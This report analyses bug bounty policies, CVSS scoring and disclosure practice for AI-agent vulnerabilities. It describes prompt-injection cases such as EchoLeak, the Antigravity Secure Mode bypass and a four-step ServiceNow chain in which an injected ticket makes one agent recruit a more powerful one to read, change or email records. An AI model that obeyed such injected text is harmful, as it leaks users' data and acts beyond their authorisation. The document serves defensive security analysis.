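The dollar figures for Google are the top rewards in SecurityWeek's account. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the overall maximum at $30,000.

Microsoft has its own severity classes, which are separate from the CVSS bands even though both scales use the word "critical". Microsoft classes an injection that steals another user's data without a click as Critical, regardless of how much data it takes. EchoLeak would therefore be Critical on Microsoft's scale whether its CVSS score was Microsoft's 9.3 or the NVD's 7.5.

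### One report, four answers

Suppose a finder shows that text in a shared document can make an assistant send one of the user's private files to an outsider. The user had requested only a summary, and the assistant sent the file without asking for confirmation.

Microsoft would probably rate this flaw Critical. It pays $2,000 to $8,000 for a Critical flaw filed under "inference manipulation", its term for steering a model's response, and $4,000 to $12,000 for one filed under "information disclosure". When a report qualifies for several awards, the finder gets the highest.

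Rewards within each category vary with the quality of the report. A badly written report of a Critical disclosure flaw earns $4,000, which is less than the $6,000 for a well-written report of an Important one, so the reward is a poor guide to severity. These rates apply only to personal accounts. For the workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft ran a bounty for participants in a hacking event between 17 February and 18 March 2026. It paid at most $8,000 for a Critical disclosure flaw, even though an employer's files may well be more sensitive than a consumer's. Outside the event, a finder can seek a reward under Microsoft's standard policy. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft has extended bounties to all its products.

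Google pays up to $15,000 for a flaw that lets injected text steal a user's data through an assistant in a flagship product, such as Gemini or the main Workspace applications, and up to $10,000 if the assistant is in the lowest product tier. The maximum for a flagship product is $20,000 if the injected text makes the assistant alter the user's files. Google therefore offers more for tampering than for theft, whereas Microsoft puts both in the same class and CVSS gives them the same weight.

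OpenAI would accept the report if the attack worked at least half the time. The leak fits OpenAI's description of a hijacked agent that reveals a user's sensitive information.

Anthropic's answer is the hardest to predict. A finder could argue that the flaw is in the product's code, which let the model send a file without checking the destination. A reviewer could reply that the model responded badly to a document. The finder has the better argument, because the exclusion for "model content and responses" seems to be aimed at offensive or false text. The $100 payment also supports the finder's argument.

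A programme that doesn't belong to a vendor can use a simpler test. 0DIN's *Program Scope* covers attacks that make an application read, write or execute something without authorisation. A stolen file counts as a "read violation", worth $1,000 to $5,000. Attacks that change only the model's output fall under a different part of the programme.

### When the user approved the action

Small changes to the hypothetical report can change how vendors treat it. If the assistant asks "Send this file?" and the user clicks yes, Google may have no reason to pay, because its rules, as SecurityWeek describes them, cover leaks of sensitive information "without user approval". If the attack needs an ordinary click that doesn't approve anything, Microsoft would lower the severity from Critical to Important and halve the top disclosure reward to $6,000. Microsoft says attacks needing "extensive or unlikely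 user actions" typically earn nothing.

Vendors have a good argument for these rules. A confirmation step is meant to let a person stop a bad action, and the software can't detect whether someone who clicks yes has understood the question. If every approved action could count as a flaw, any tool that sends files would be defective.

Finders can reply that the user often lacks the information to decide. If a confirmation box shows the file's name but not the recipient, the user can't spot the theft. Someone who confirms forty harmless actions a day will also probably stop reading the boxes. A sensible reviewer would treat the user's approval as a defence only if the box described the action that followed.

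Some products let an agent act without asking the user first. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes several flaws in Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent, including that the agent could call tools connected through the Model Context Protocol without a person's approval. A vendor can defend this as a design choice, since constant approval requests make an agent less useful, but it then can't blame the user for what the agent does.

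### Intended behaviour and known issues

Google rejected several reports about Antigravity soon after its release in November 2025. Willison quotes a researcher whose report Google had marked "intended behavior". In *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), another finder describes an injection that triggered the agent's tools. Google told the finder that this was expected behaviour or a known issue, and out of scope. Google's public page for the product listed data theft and code execution through injections in the agent's browser as known issues, so finders couldn't claim a reward for them.

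A vendor that calls a behaviour intended sees nothing to repair, while one that calls it a known issue admits a problem but won't pay for further reports of it. This is reasonable, and Microsoft likewise excludes types of flaw for which it is already investigating a broad remedy. But customers need to hear about a known issue at least as much as a new one. Google did publish its list of known issues, although according to Embrace The Red it began doing so only after researchers had started to send reports.

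Google was more receptive to a later report about Antigravity. Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security found that an injection could run code on the user's computer even in Secure Mode, a setting meant to restrict the agent. The call that the attack used never went through the mode's checks. According to Pillar's timeline, as reported by CyberScoop, Google received the report on 6 January 2026, patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty.

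Both this attack and the rejected ones used injected text to make the agent do something harmful. The outcomes differed most likely because this attack broke a specific promise the vendor had made to users about Secure Mode. A finder therefore has a much stronger case if they can identify an advertised protection that the attack defeated. The drawback of this standard is that a vendor that promises little has to acknowledge fewer flaws.

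### Default settings in Now Assist

In November 2025, two months before it published BodySnatcher, AppOmni reported a problem with the default settings of Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features. Under these settings, newly published agents joined the same team and could discover one another, so that one agent could pass a task to another better equipped for it.

AppOmni showed how an attacker could misuse this:

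1. Someone with few privileges writes instructions into a text field of a record, such as a support ticket.
2. An employee with more privileges asks a harmless agent to process the ticket.
3. The agent reads the instructions and recruits a more powerful agent.
4. The second agent reads or changes other records, or sends data out by email.

The agents act with the privileges of the employee who started the conversation, not the person who wrote the ticket. AppOmni says the attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on. AppOmni recommended that customers run powerful agents in supervised mode, divide agents into teams by duty and monitor what they do.

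ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain it. Aaron Costello, who found the problem, agreed that the default settings produced it, rather than a bug in the AI. They disagreed about whether customers should have to change those settings.

ServiceNow can argue that customers bought agents that collaborate. No access check failed, because the employee was allowed to do everything the agents did. Customers could already supervise or separate their agents, and only they know which agents need to work together. A sudden change to the defaults might also stop legitimate work across many companies.

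AppOmni's case rests on ServiceNow having chosen the settings. "Misconfigured" suggests that the customers made a mistake, but they had kept the product's defaults. An administrator who publishes a ticket-sorting agent has little reason to expect that it can call on another agent that edits user records. The access checks also tested the wrong person's rights, because the instructions came from the ticket's author, which makes this another confused deputy problem, this time involving two agents.

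AppOmni has the stronger case on the defaults, because ServiceNow could have shipped the feature turned off and let customers turn it on. ServiceNow has a stronger defence when a customer reads a clear warning and then deliberately removes supervision from a powerful agent. The updated documentation should make that defence apply more often in future, but it doesn't help customers who set up their agents earlier and never read it.

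Microsoft's rules for the 2026 hacking event made payment depend partly on how Microsoft chose to address a flaw. They excluded flaws in a "user-created agent that has an insecure design" and flaws that Microsoft addresses by updating documentation without changing the product. Under a rule like the second, a finding like AppOmni's would earn nothing if the vendor responded only by updating its documentation.

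### Attacks that work only some of the time

OpenAI requires an attack to be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time, which is an unusually precise threshold. Reviewers can use it to reject an attack that worked once by chance, and finders know how reliable an attack must be. A vendor also needs a repeatable attack to check whether a repair has worked.

OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold is high given that attackers can try again. If an injection succeeds 40 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6⁵). OpenAI could reject a report of that injection under its threshold, even though the attack would probably succeed against someone who received five malicious messages.

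The announcement doesn't specify how many attempts a reviewer should make. If a reviewer made ten attempts and required five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 50 per cent would fail the test about 38 per cent of the time. The success rate may also change when OpenAI updates the model. Finders who record the number of attempts, the dates and the model version give reviewers much less reason to doubt their results.

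A lower threshold would let in more real attacks but also more noise. A programme could reasonably set a lower threshold for attacks by email, which can reach many victims, than for attacks that require access to a company's internal documents for each attempt.

### Whether the fault lies in the model, the protocol or the product

An agent may depend on products from several companies. Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's models, and Microsoft tells finders to report vulnerabilities in those models to OpenAI. This makes sense if the flaw is in how OpenAI serves the model. It works badly for prompt injection, because the product's maker can restrict what the model can access and send even if it can't change the model.

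The Model Context Protocol (MCP) led to a similar dispute in April 2026. Anthropic created the protocol and publishes official software kits that developers use to add it to their products. A product can connect to a tool by starting it as a program on the same computer, using a command stored in the product's settings. The firm OX Security reported that the kits would run any command in those settings, even one unrelated to starting a tool. If a product let outsiders influence the settings, an attacker could run commands on the machine. Anthropic called the behaviour expected and declined to change the protocol's design.

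Anthropic's best argument is that a setting for starting programs has to be able to start programs, and the kit cannot check which commands the computer's owner wants. A product that lets strangers write to that setting has failed to protect it, just as if it had let them edit its start-up files.

OX's best argument is that too many developers had made the same mistake. When many products are built on one kit, a safer default in the kit protects all of them, including those whose makers never hear about the problem. Developers may also assume that an official kit has already made the security decisions for them.

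Anthropic seems right that the vulnerability is in the products that expose the setting, and some of their makers issued fixes. OX's proposal to add a list of permitted commands to the kit is still good engineering. It would inconvenience some developers, but it would take much less work than finding and repairing every product that carelessly exposes the setting.

### When a prompt injection receives a CVE

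The CVE Program has no separate test for prompt injection. It applies its usual definition of a vulnerability, which covers damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also conditions that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy".

Whether an injection qualifies therefore depends on what it does in a particular product. EchoLeak received an identifier because it could leak a company's data through Copilot. The injection that stole a file in the hypothetical report should qualify for the same reason, but one that only produces an insult or gets past a filter should not. The general tendency of language models to follow injected text is also a poor candidate, because it isn't specific to one product that a supplier could fix.

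The word "implicit" matters in disputes about intended behaviour. ServiceNow may never have written a rule against a ticket's author changing other people's records through an agent, but most customers would assume one. If that assumption counts, AppOmni's finding could meet the definition even though every component worked as designed. The MCP behaviour is a weaker candidate because whoever controls a start-up command normally has authority over the machine.

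Much of what counts as a vulnerability under the CVE rules is a matter of judgement, and a vendor that is the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products makes the first decision. Bounty decisions are separate, so a vendor may decline to pay for a duplicate report, or for a flaw in a product the programme doesn't cover, and still have to assign the flaw a CVE ID.

### What a refusal costs

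A flaw without a CVE identifier usually has no published severity score, and security teams that track flaws by CVE number can miss it. Customers may also receive no advisory, so a company using Now Assist could have learned about the default settings from AppOmni or the press rather than from ServiceNow.

When a vendor rejects a report, the details can also become public before a fix exists. *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* disclosed its attack because Google had declared it out of scope. Embrace The Red withheld its attack text and described how users could protect themselves, which warned customers while giving attackers less help.

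Vendors can accept a report of a flaw without telling users about it. The researcher Aonan Guan showed that prompt injections could steal passwords and access keys through three coding agents that work with GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount. According to The Next Web, none of them issued a CVE or a public advisory, so people still running older versions had no warning. Vendors have a weak case for not issuing CVEs when a newer version is safer and customers have to choose to install it, though they could argue that a stream of CVEs for variations on one unsolved problem would teach customers little.

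As a partial remedy, Google's main bounty programme will automatically publish reports that are submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the repair and seven since the reward. Google did not say in its announcement whether this rule covers its AI programme. Even if so, the rule would not apply to reports with rewards as small as those from Anthropic and GitHub, which are far below the threshold, or to reports that Google rejects as intended behaviour, which earn nothing.

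## Whether raters agree and whether scores predict harm

Once a vendor accepts a report, someone scores the flaw, and security teams plan their repairs around the score. This works only if another competent rater would give a similar score, and if high-scoring flaws do more harm than low-scoring ones. Researchers have tested both conditions, but mostly on ordinary software rather than AI agents.

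### How often people agree

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently, even for very common kinds of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rated the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of them gave different severity ratings than they had the first time. The study used familiar flaws in ordinary software. Raters probably agree even less about flaws in agents, for which FIRST offers no specific guidance.

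Published scores also differ, as Microsoft's and the NVD's did for EchoLeak. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) compares two sets of published scores for four flaws reported through Huntr, a bounty platform for AI and machine-learning software. One set comes from the CVSS vectors that the vendor and the finder agree on through Huntr, and the other comes from the NVD, which scored the flaws separately.

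Huntr's and the NVD's scores matched for one of the four flaws, which let an attacker overwrite files. For two flaws that let an attacker run commands, Huntr's scores were 9.3 and 9.4, and the NVD's were 8.8 and 9.8. For the fourth, which let someone change an account's email address without entering a password, Huntr's score was 8.1 ("high") and the NVD's was 3.5 ("low"). Neither source's scores were consistently higher, and the scores for two of the four flaws fell into different severity bands. Four flaws are far too few to estimate how often such disagreements occur, but they show that an error of several points is possible even after a vendor and a finder have negotiated the score.

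### Fewer second opinions

Comparisons like this need two scores for the same flaw. The NVD has supplied far fewer second scores since April 2026, when NIST stopped routinely rescoring flaws that a CNA had already scored.

The new policy also affects flaws that nobody has scored. NIST calls its work on a record "enrichment", which includes adding a severity score and a list of affected products. For a flaw in a new open-source agent, the process now works like this:

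1. A CNA publishes the CVE record, and the NVD lists it.
2. NIST checks it against the three priority criteria: known exploitation, federal use and critical software.
3. If none of these applies, the record gets the status "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment".
4. If the CNA supplied a score, that is the only score. If it did not, the flaw has none.
5. Anyone can email NIST to ask for an analysis, which it will schedule "as resources allow".

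Many AI tools will probably stop at the third step, because they are too new to be established in government and don't clearly belong to a critical type of software. A flaw can still qualify later if attackers start using it, but the independent score then comes too late to give a warning. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

Older flaws have the same problem. The NVD has had a backlog since early 2024, and NIST moved every backlogged record published before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category, although it may return to some of them. NIST has always prioritized flaws known to be exploited, so none of those were in the backlog. The records it moved could include flaws in the first generation of agent tools.

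NIST says it dropped second scores because they duplicate effort, and submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. The argument is fair where the two scores would have matched, but nobody can tell where that is without doing the second rating.

For some products, the remaining score comes from a third party rather than the vendor. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026) counts 413 published CVE records for the OpenClaw agent as of 6 May 2026. VulnCheck, a security firm that acts as a CNA, had assigned 376 of them. For records published since NIST changed its policy, VulnCheck's CVSS score will usually be the only one available. This avoids the vendor's conflict of interest, but if VulnCheck habitually answers one CVSS question too severely, the same mistake will affect hundreds of scores.

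### The same threats under two methods

Raters can also disagree because they use different methods. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences for systems built on language models, then rated each threat using both CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating, a general method unrelated to AIVSS. Six threats were critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS.

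Under the OWASP method, a rater answers eight questions about likelihood, such as how skilled an attacker must be and how much the attacker could gain, and four about technical damage. Each answer is a number from 0 to 9. The rater averages each group, and the threat is rated critical if both averages are at least 6.

The threat with the most severe OWASP rating averaged 6.8 for likelihood and 9.0 for damage. Its CVSS score was 8.3, which is "high". Moia and colleagues rated its attack complexity as high, and changing that one answer to low would raise the score to 9.6, or "critical". They rated attack complexity as high for all six threats, and also answered that each attack requires a user to take part. Their finding that no threat is critical under CVSS therefore depends heavily on how they imagined the attacks.

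The two methods also combine damage ratings differently. For most jailbreaks, Moia and colleagues recorded a severe loss of integrity and little other damage. OWASP's method averages the four damage ratings, so a 9 for integrity and 2, 1 and 1 for the others give 3.25. The CVSS formula gives much more weight to a single severe loss, and under it these jailbreaks score 7.6.

OWASP's labels can even be inconsistent with its numbers. One threat with averages of 5.8 and 5.8 is rated "medium", while another with 6.5 and 3.8 is rated "high", although multiplying the averages gives about 33 for the first and 24 for the second. This happens because both of the first threat's averages fall just short of the threshold, while one of the second's passes it.

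Moia and colleagues' comparison of the two methods shows that the choice of method can change a severity label, but they had no outside measure of severity to determine which label is right. They invented one attack scenario per threat, assumed that the system was vulnerable to it, and described the scores as their own interpretations.

### Malicious skills with low scores

SkillVetBench seems to offer better evidence that CVSS underrates security flaws in agents, because it starts from skills that were already labelled. Hossain and colleagues took 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills from an earlier benchmark that Hossain also led. They had a language model give each skill a CVSS vector, SARS ratings and a verdict.

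Skills in the "data exposure" category had a mean CVSS score of 1.84, near the bottom of the scale, yet the model classified them as suspicious. Their average SARS ratings give a score of 5.1, or "medium". Supply-chain skills had a similar pattern, with a mean CVSS score of 2.30. Hossain and colleagues conclude that CVSS misses dangers in a skill's written instructions.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The same model produced the low CVSS scores and the suspicious verdicts, so the gap might come from how it fills in CVSS vectors. Malicious skills are also a poor test of a vulnerability score. CVSS rates weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, but a malicious skill is the attacker's own tool, like a computer virus, so a low score for one is not surprising.

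The labels provide an independent check on the verdicts, which according to the paper correctly separated all 100 skills. But one of its tables gives a precision of 0.96, which implies that about three harmless skills were wrongly flagged. The choice of model makes a much bigger difference. On the labelled set, the share of skills flagged as vulnerable was 95 per cent with Qwen2.5-32B and 35 per cent with Mixtral-8x7B.

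### Language models as raters

Reports arrive faster than people can read them, so vendors have good reason to try automated scoring. Feng and colleagues tested it on 240 Huntr reports, using eight language models with up to four prompt styles each, for 30 combinations in total. They took the vectors that vendors and finders had agreed on as ground truth.

The best combinations put 119 of the 240 reports in the right severity band, compared with 94 for a program that always answered "medium". The smallest average difference from the agreed score was 1.58 points, enough to move many flaws into another band. Training small models on other bounty reports raised the best result to 56 per cent, but the researchers picked that set-up by its performance on the test reports, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

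Most of the errors were overestimates. Every combination scored at least 45 per cent of the reports too high, and the worst did so for 91 per cent. The models almost never recognised a minor flaw. When given an example to follow, no model identified more than one of the 25 reports rated "low". A security team that relied on these scores would have a long list of seemingly urgent work and would struggle to pick out the minor flaws.

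Some mistakes were simple arithmetic errors. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B both gave 9.8 for a vector that scores 10.0. An easy fix is to have the model choose the vector's values and a calculator compute the score.

None of the eight models is newer than early 2025, so they are old by late 2026. Feng and colleagues argue that stronger models won't solve the problem, because DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did no better than GPT-4o. That is weak evidence about models released more than a year later. Feng and colleagues also tested a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports. It made no arithmetic mistakes but still overrated one report.

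Hossain's model could also overrate severity. It gave the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 to windows-control, a skill that lets an agent use a computer's mouse and keyboard, and entered "attacked" for exploit maturity. Hossain and colleagues say this entry means confirmed active exploitation, but their model reads only a skill's files, so it can't observe attacks. The entry didn't raise the score, because CVSS 4.0 assumes attacks unless a rater says otherwise, but it could still mislead anyone who took it as evidence of attacks.

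In *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to score flaws from the program's code, before anyone had written a description. They gave language models C and C++ snippets of 50 to 300 characters, with up to three scored examples. They recommend CodeLlama2-7B for companies that want a small model on their own machines. Its mean squared error was about 7, or a typical error of about 2.6 points. Always answering 6 would give a squared error of at most 4 for any flaw whose true score is between 4 and 8.

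A short code snippet leaves out much of what a rater needs. *CoSA* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in a library that decodes GIF images. The faulty function only processes bytes in memory, so the flaw seems to need a local file. But another function in the program appears able to fetch an image from the internet and pass it to the decoder, which supports the NVD's answer of "network" for Attack Vector.

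CoSA, their system, deals with this by searching the whole program:

1. It maps which functions call which others, and discards those far from the flaw.
2. A language model explores what remains and collects evidence for each CVSS question.
3. It writes a short summary of the evidence for each question.
4. A smaller model predicts the answers from the summaries.

Jiang and colleagues improved accuracy by 14.4 per cent over the best earlier method on a dataset of 6,816 examples with known CVSS answers. Those answers were again existing human ratings, and the team had removed inconsistent entries. Removing them is sensible for training, but it may also have excluded the cases on which people disagree, making the test easier than real work. The method also needs the source code, so outsiders couldn't use it on a hosted agent like Copilot. Even with the code, the evidence needed to rate an agent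 may be in its configuration, such as which mailboxes it can open.

### How wording moves a score

Feng and colleagues examined the models' explanations for a handful of reports and found three recurring mistakes. The models treated possible damage as actual damage. They treated severe damage as proof that an attack had crossed a security boundary, which the Scope metric in CVSS 3.1 records separately. They also assumed the worst when a report left something out.

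The file-overwriting flaw illustrates the first mistake. The finder wrote that an attacker could, for instance, plant a login key on the server. The agreed vector records no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself reveals no data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated that loss "high", on the grounds that an attacker with a planted key would take over the server and then steal data.

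For the second mistake, the researchers used an example from FIRST's specification, in which a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. FIRST rates the scope as unchanged because Word and the files are under the same authority. All eight models answered "changed". Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly, although it may have remembered the published answer.

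The third mistake is less clearly a mistake. FIRST wants raters to score what they know, but it also tells them to assume a reasonable worst case for flaws in software libraries, and the NVD assumes the worst when a vendor withholds details. A model that assumes the worst is therefore following one of two established human practices. It also has difficulty with minor flaws, because it can justify a high score with one plausible attack, but to justify a low score it must rule out every worse attack, and reports rarely contain enough information for that.

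The account flaw described above shows how far wording can move a score. An attacker who changes the email address on someone's account might then be able to reset the password and take the account over, but the finder never claimed this. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original report and then a rewritten version, which separated what the finder had demonstrated from what the finder said might follow. The flaw ended up with five different scores:

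| Source of the score | Score |
|---|---|
| Huntr, counting an account takeover | 8.1 |
| Model, from the original report | 6.1 |
| Model, from the rewritten report | 4.2 |
| NVD | 3.5 |
| Model, from an earlier rewrite that stated that the finder had not claimed a takeover | 2.4 |

The flaw was the same throughout, and a single sentence in the rewritten report accounts for much of the difference between the scores of 4.2 and 2.4. A case study of one flaw can't show how large this effect usually is, but it shows that the people who write and edit reports have some control over the score. Finders who earn more for severe flaws have a reason to use that control.

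Agent flaws are especially prone to this because a report can list many harmful actions that a flaw in an agent with broad tools "could lead to". For example, BodySnatcher's base score of 10.0 is based partly on damage to connected systems that nobody demonstrated.

A strict rule against speculation can lead raters to score a flaw too low. Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, scored the file-overwriting flaw 4.0 from the rewritten report because it counted only the new file that the finder had created as a demonstration. Finders often choose a harmless demonstration on purpose, so scoring only what happened would penalise them for being careful. Feng and colleagues propose scoring the capability that the attacker holds immediately after using the flaw. For the mail assistant in the earlier example, this means being able to read the employee's mailbox and send messages as her. The rater wouldn't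 count what a thief might later do with the contents.

### Severity and exploitation

Even perfect agreement among raters wouldn't show that their scores predict attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), one of two other sources that deal with attacks directly, forecasts attacks over the next thirty days. According to Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, the first version was a logistic regression (a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes) with 16 inputs, and its developers later switched to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. EPSS uses CVSS data as an input, so the two systems aren't fully independent.

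CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A flaw without an identifier is left out even if attackers are using it, which excludes the password-stealing injections in the three coding agents described earlier.

Flaws with the same severity score can have very different predicted chances of being exploited. BodySnatcher and EchoLeak both have a published score of 9.3, but EchoLeak's EPSS probability is far higher.

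For software in general, CVSS is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, found that fixing flaws because they had high CVSS scores was no better than picking flaws to fix at random. Whether attack code had been published was a better guide. Their data predate the current versions of CVSS, but *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a reference group of 13,199 GitHub security advisories. About half were rated high or critical, although their predicted chances of exploitation were generally low.

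Part of the reason is that 10.9 per cent of advisories in that group were rated critical. Suppose attackers used only 2 per cent of all flaws. Even if CVSS had rated every one of those critical, more than 80 per cent of the critical flaws would never have been used in an attack.

Severity scores can also arrive too late to help a company decide what to repair first. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues cite earlier research in which roughly half of real-world exploits occurred before anyone had published a CVSS score.

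CVSS is meant to measure severity, not the likelihood of attack, so none of this means it fails at its purpose. There seems to be no comparable study of whether CVSS scores predict the exploitation of agent flaws. Attackers have exploited flaws in Langflow and Flowise, two tools for building agents, but a few cases can't establish how often such flaws are exploited.

EPSS may also do worse on agents than on ordinary software, since it is trained only on detected attacks. Security tools can often recognise the traffic of a known exploit, but a prompt injection may be a few sentences of ordinary English in an email. If the agent then sends a file through an approved account, there may be nothing unusual in the victim's logs. A low EPSS score for such a flaw could therefore mean either that attackers aren't interested in it or that their attacks go undetected.

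### The 10.0s and the rest

News outlets mostly report scores near the top of the scale. They widely reported a score of 10.0 for a flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. EchoLeak and BodySnatcher, which each scored 9.3, also received wide coverage. Someone who knew only these three flaws might conclude that flaws in agents are usually critical.

OpenClaw is a useful comparison because its maintainers publish advisories for minor flaws as well as serious ones. When the project had 255 advisories, the security firm Socket noted that many concerned authorisation checks, limits on running commands and plug-in boundaries. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) later covered 470 advisories up to 15 April 2026, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports 602 by 15 May.

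The 470-advisory study gives severity counts for two areas that it considers especially worrying. One is the gateway, through which other programs communicate with the agent, and the other is the boundary of the container meant to isolate it from the rest of the computer. The last row has the GitHub reference group for comparison:

| Group | Critical | High | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw gateway (121 advisories) | 7 (6%) | 47 (39%) | 67 (55%) |
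| OpenClaw container boundary (39 advisories) | 2 (5%) | 14 (36%) | 23 (59%) |
| GitHub advisories for all software (13,199) | 10.9% | 39.4% | 49.7% |

Even in these two areas, only about one advisory in eighteen was critical, roughly half the share across GitHub. The gateway had more critical and high-severity advisories than any other part of OpenClaw, so the critical share of the remaining 310 advisories is probably not much higher. An agent flaw can deserve a 10.0, but the typical OpenClaw advisory is far less severe.

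Most of these advisories also have little to do with language models. Of the 119 that flyingpenguin sorted by cause, 47 were failures to verify who sent a message or request, and 41 were missing or faulty permission checks. Only three involved steering the model or feeding it text that the software wrongly trusted. Because the sample is mostly ordinary bugs, it provides little evidence of how severe prompt injections usually are.

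The totals are also a doubtful measure of how insecure OpenClaw is. On 17 April 2026 alone, 39 advisories appeared. From the pattern of account names and credits, flyingpenguin infers that one person with an automated tool was responsible for most of them. The post is openly hostile to OpenClaw and offers no direct proof, but such a sudden batch suggests that the count depends partly on how hard people look for flaws.

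Many of the flaws also have no score. GitHub's central advisory database held 113 OpenClaw entries when flyingpenguin examined it, and 74 had neither a CVE identifier nor a CVSS vector. An average score calculated from the published vectors would therefore leave out about two-thirds of these entries.

None of OpenClaw's flaws seems to be in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, although attack code is public for about forty of them. Attackers may have ignored these flaws, or their attacks may not have been traced. People run OpenClaw on their own computers, often without a security team, and someone whose agent has leaked a password may never find out how it happened.

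## Disclosing a flaw in a hosted service with many customers

Customers can't act on a severity score until they know about the flaw. Most finders and vendors follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and withholds the details until the vendor fixes it or an agreed date passes. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) sets out how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, also covers what finders do and how a neutral coordinator can step in when a vendor doesn't answer.

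### From private report to public account

The process usually goes like this:

1. The finder sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and the vendor acknowledges it.
2. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and works out which products and versions have it.
3. The vendor rates its severity, which largely decides how soon engineers start on it.
4. The engineers write a fix and test that it doesn't break anything else.
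5. The vendor releases the fix and tells customers what they have to do.
6. A CNA, often the vendor itself, publishes a CVE record. It may have reserved the number weeks earlier, but a reserved number has no public details attached.
7. The vendor and the finder publish their accounts, of which the finder's is usually the more technical.

Finders set deadlines because a vendor with unlimited time has little reason to hurry. The CERT Coordination Center, which runs the best-known coordination service, normally publishes 45 days after the first report. Google's research team Project Zero allows 90 days. If the vendor releases a fix within that time, the team waits 30 days after the release before publishing technical details, so that users can install the fix. Its deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports from researchers, allows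 120 days. These are the finders' own policies, and the only penalty for a vendor that misses a deadline is publication.

### When the provider runs every copy

The CERT guide distinguishes the vendor, who writes a fix, from the deployer, who installs it. Ordinary software may have thousands of deployers, and some take months to install a fix. The provider of a hosted service is both vendor and deployer, so it can protect most or all of its customers with one update. After that, an attacker who reads about the flaw can't use it against those customers, which removes the main reason for keeping the details secret.

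Before the fix, though, secrecy matters more than usual, because every customer is exposed at once and few can protect themselves. Aaron Costello, who found BodySnatcher, told The Stack that customers' hands "for the most part, are quite tied" and that they have to rely on the vendor. Warning thousands of companies is also nearly the same as publishing the flaw, because any recipient can pass the warning on and one of them may be an attacker.

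ServiceNow had this experience in June 2026 with another flaw, in its platform generally rather than specifically in its agents, that let strangers read data in some customers' instances. According to SecurityWeek's *ServiceNow Patches Vulnerability Exploited Against Some Customers*, the company updated its hosted instances on 5 June and posted an advisory that only logged-in customers could open. Someone posted a copy on Reddit, and ServiceNow later published an advisory that anyone could read.

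A private report doesn't stop other people from finding the same flaw. ServiceNow's advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026), lists a confidential bounty submission on 22 April, suspicious activity from 2 June and similar submissions from customers on 3 and 4 June. ServiceNow had reportedly treated the flaw as non-urgent for about two months, which fits a Reddit user's claim that the company knew by 7 April better than it fits ServiceNow's own date of 22 April, only 44 days before the fix. Whichever date is right, ServiceNow protected its hosted customers within days of deciding the problem was urgent. It attributed the suspicious activity to researchers, who told it they had kept no data. The outcome could have been much worse if the second party to find the flaw had been a criminal.

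Customers of a hosted service also can't test for a flaw as they could with software they install themselves, by checking the version or trying the attack on a spare copy. They don't have access to the provider's servers, and once the provider has updated those servers, no vulnerable version is left to test. Customers have to rely on the provider's statement that the flaw is gone, and often that nobody used it.

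### What was public about BodySnatcher, and when

ServiceNow is mostly a hosted service, but some customers run its platform themselves, and this complicated the disclosure of BodySnatcher. AppOmni gives the October dates, and the CVE record at MITRE gives the dates for the identifier:

| Date | Event | Who could know of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | AppOmni reports the flaw and ServiceNow acknowledges the report | The two companies |
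| 28 October | ServiceNow reserves the number CVE-2025-12420 | The two companies |
| 30 October | ServiceNow releases the fix, emails customers and posts an article crediting Costello | Customers |
| 12 January 2026 | ServiceNow publishes an advisory and the CVE record | Everyone |
| About 14 January | AppOmni's technical account is due | Everyone |

The Stack found that ServiceNow's October article was a short advisory on a portal reserved for customers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026) dates the published advisory to 12 January, the same day the CVE record appeared. Customers therefore had a warning 74 days before the general public did.

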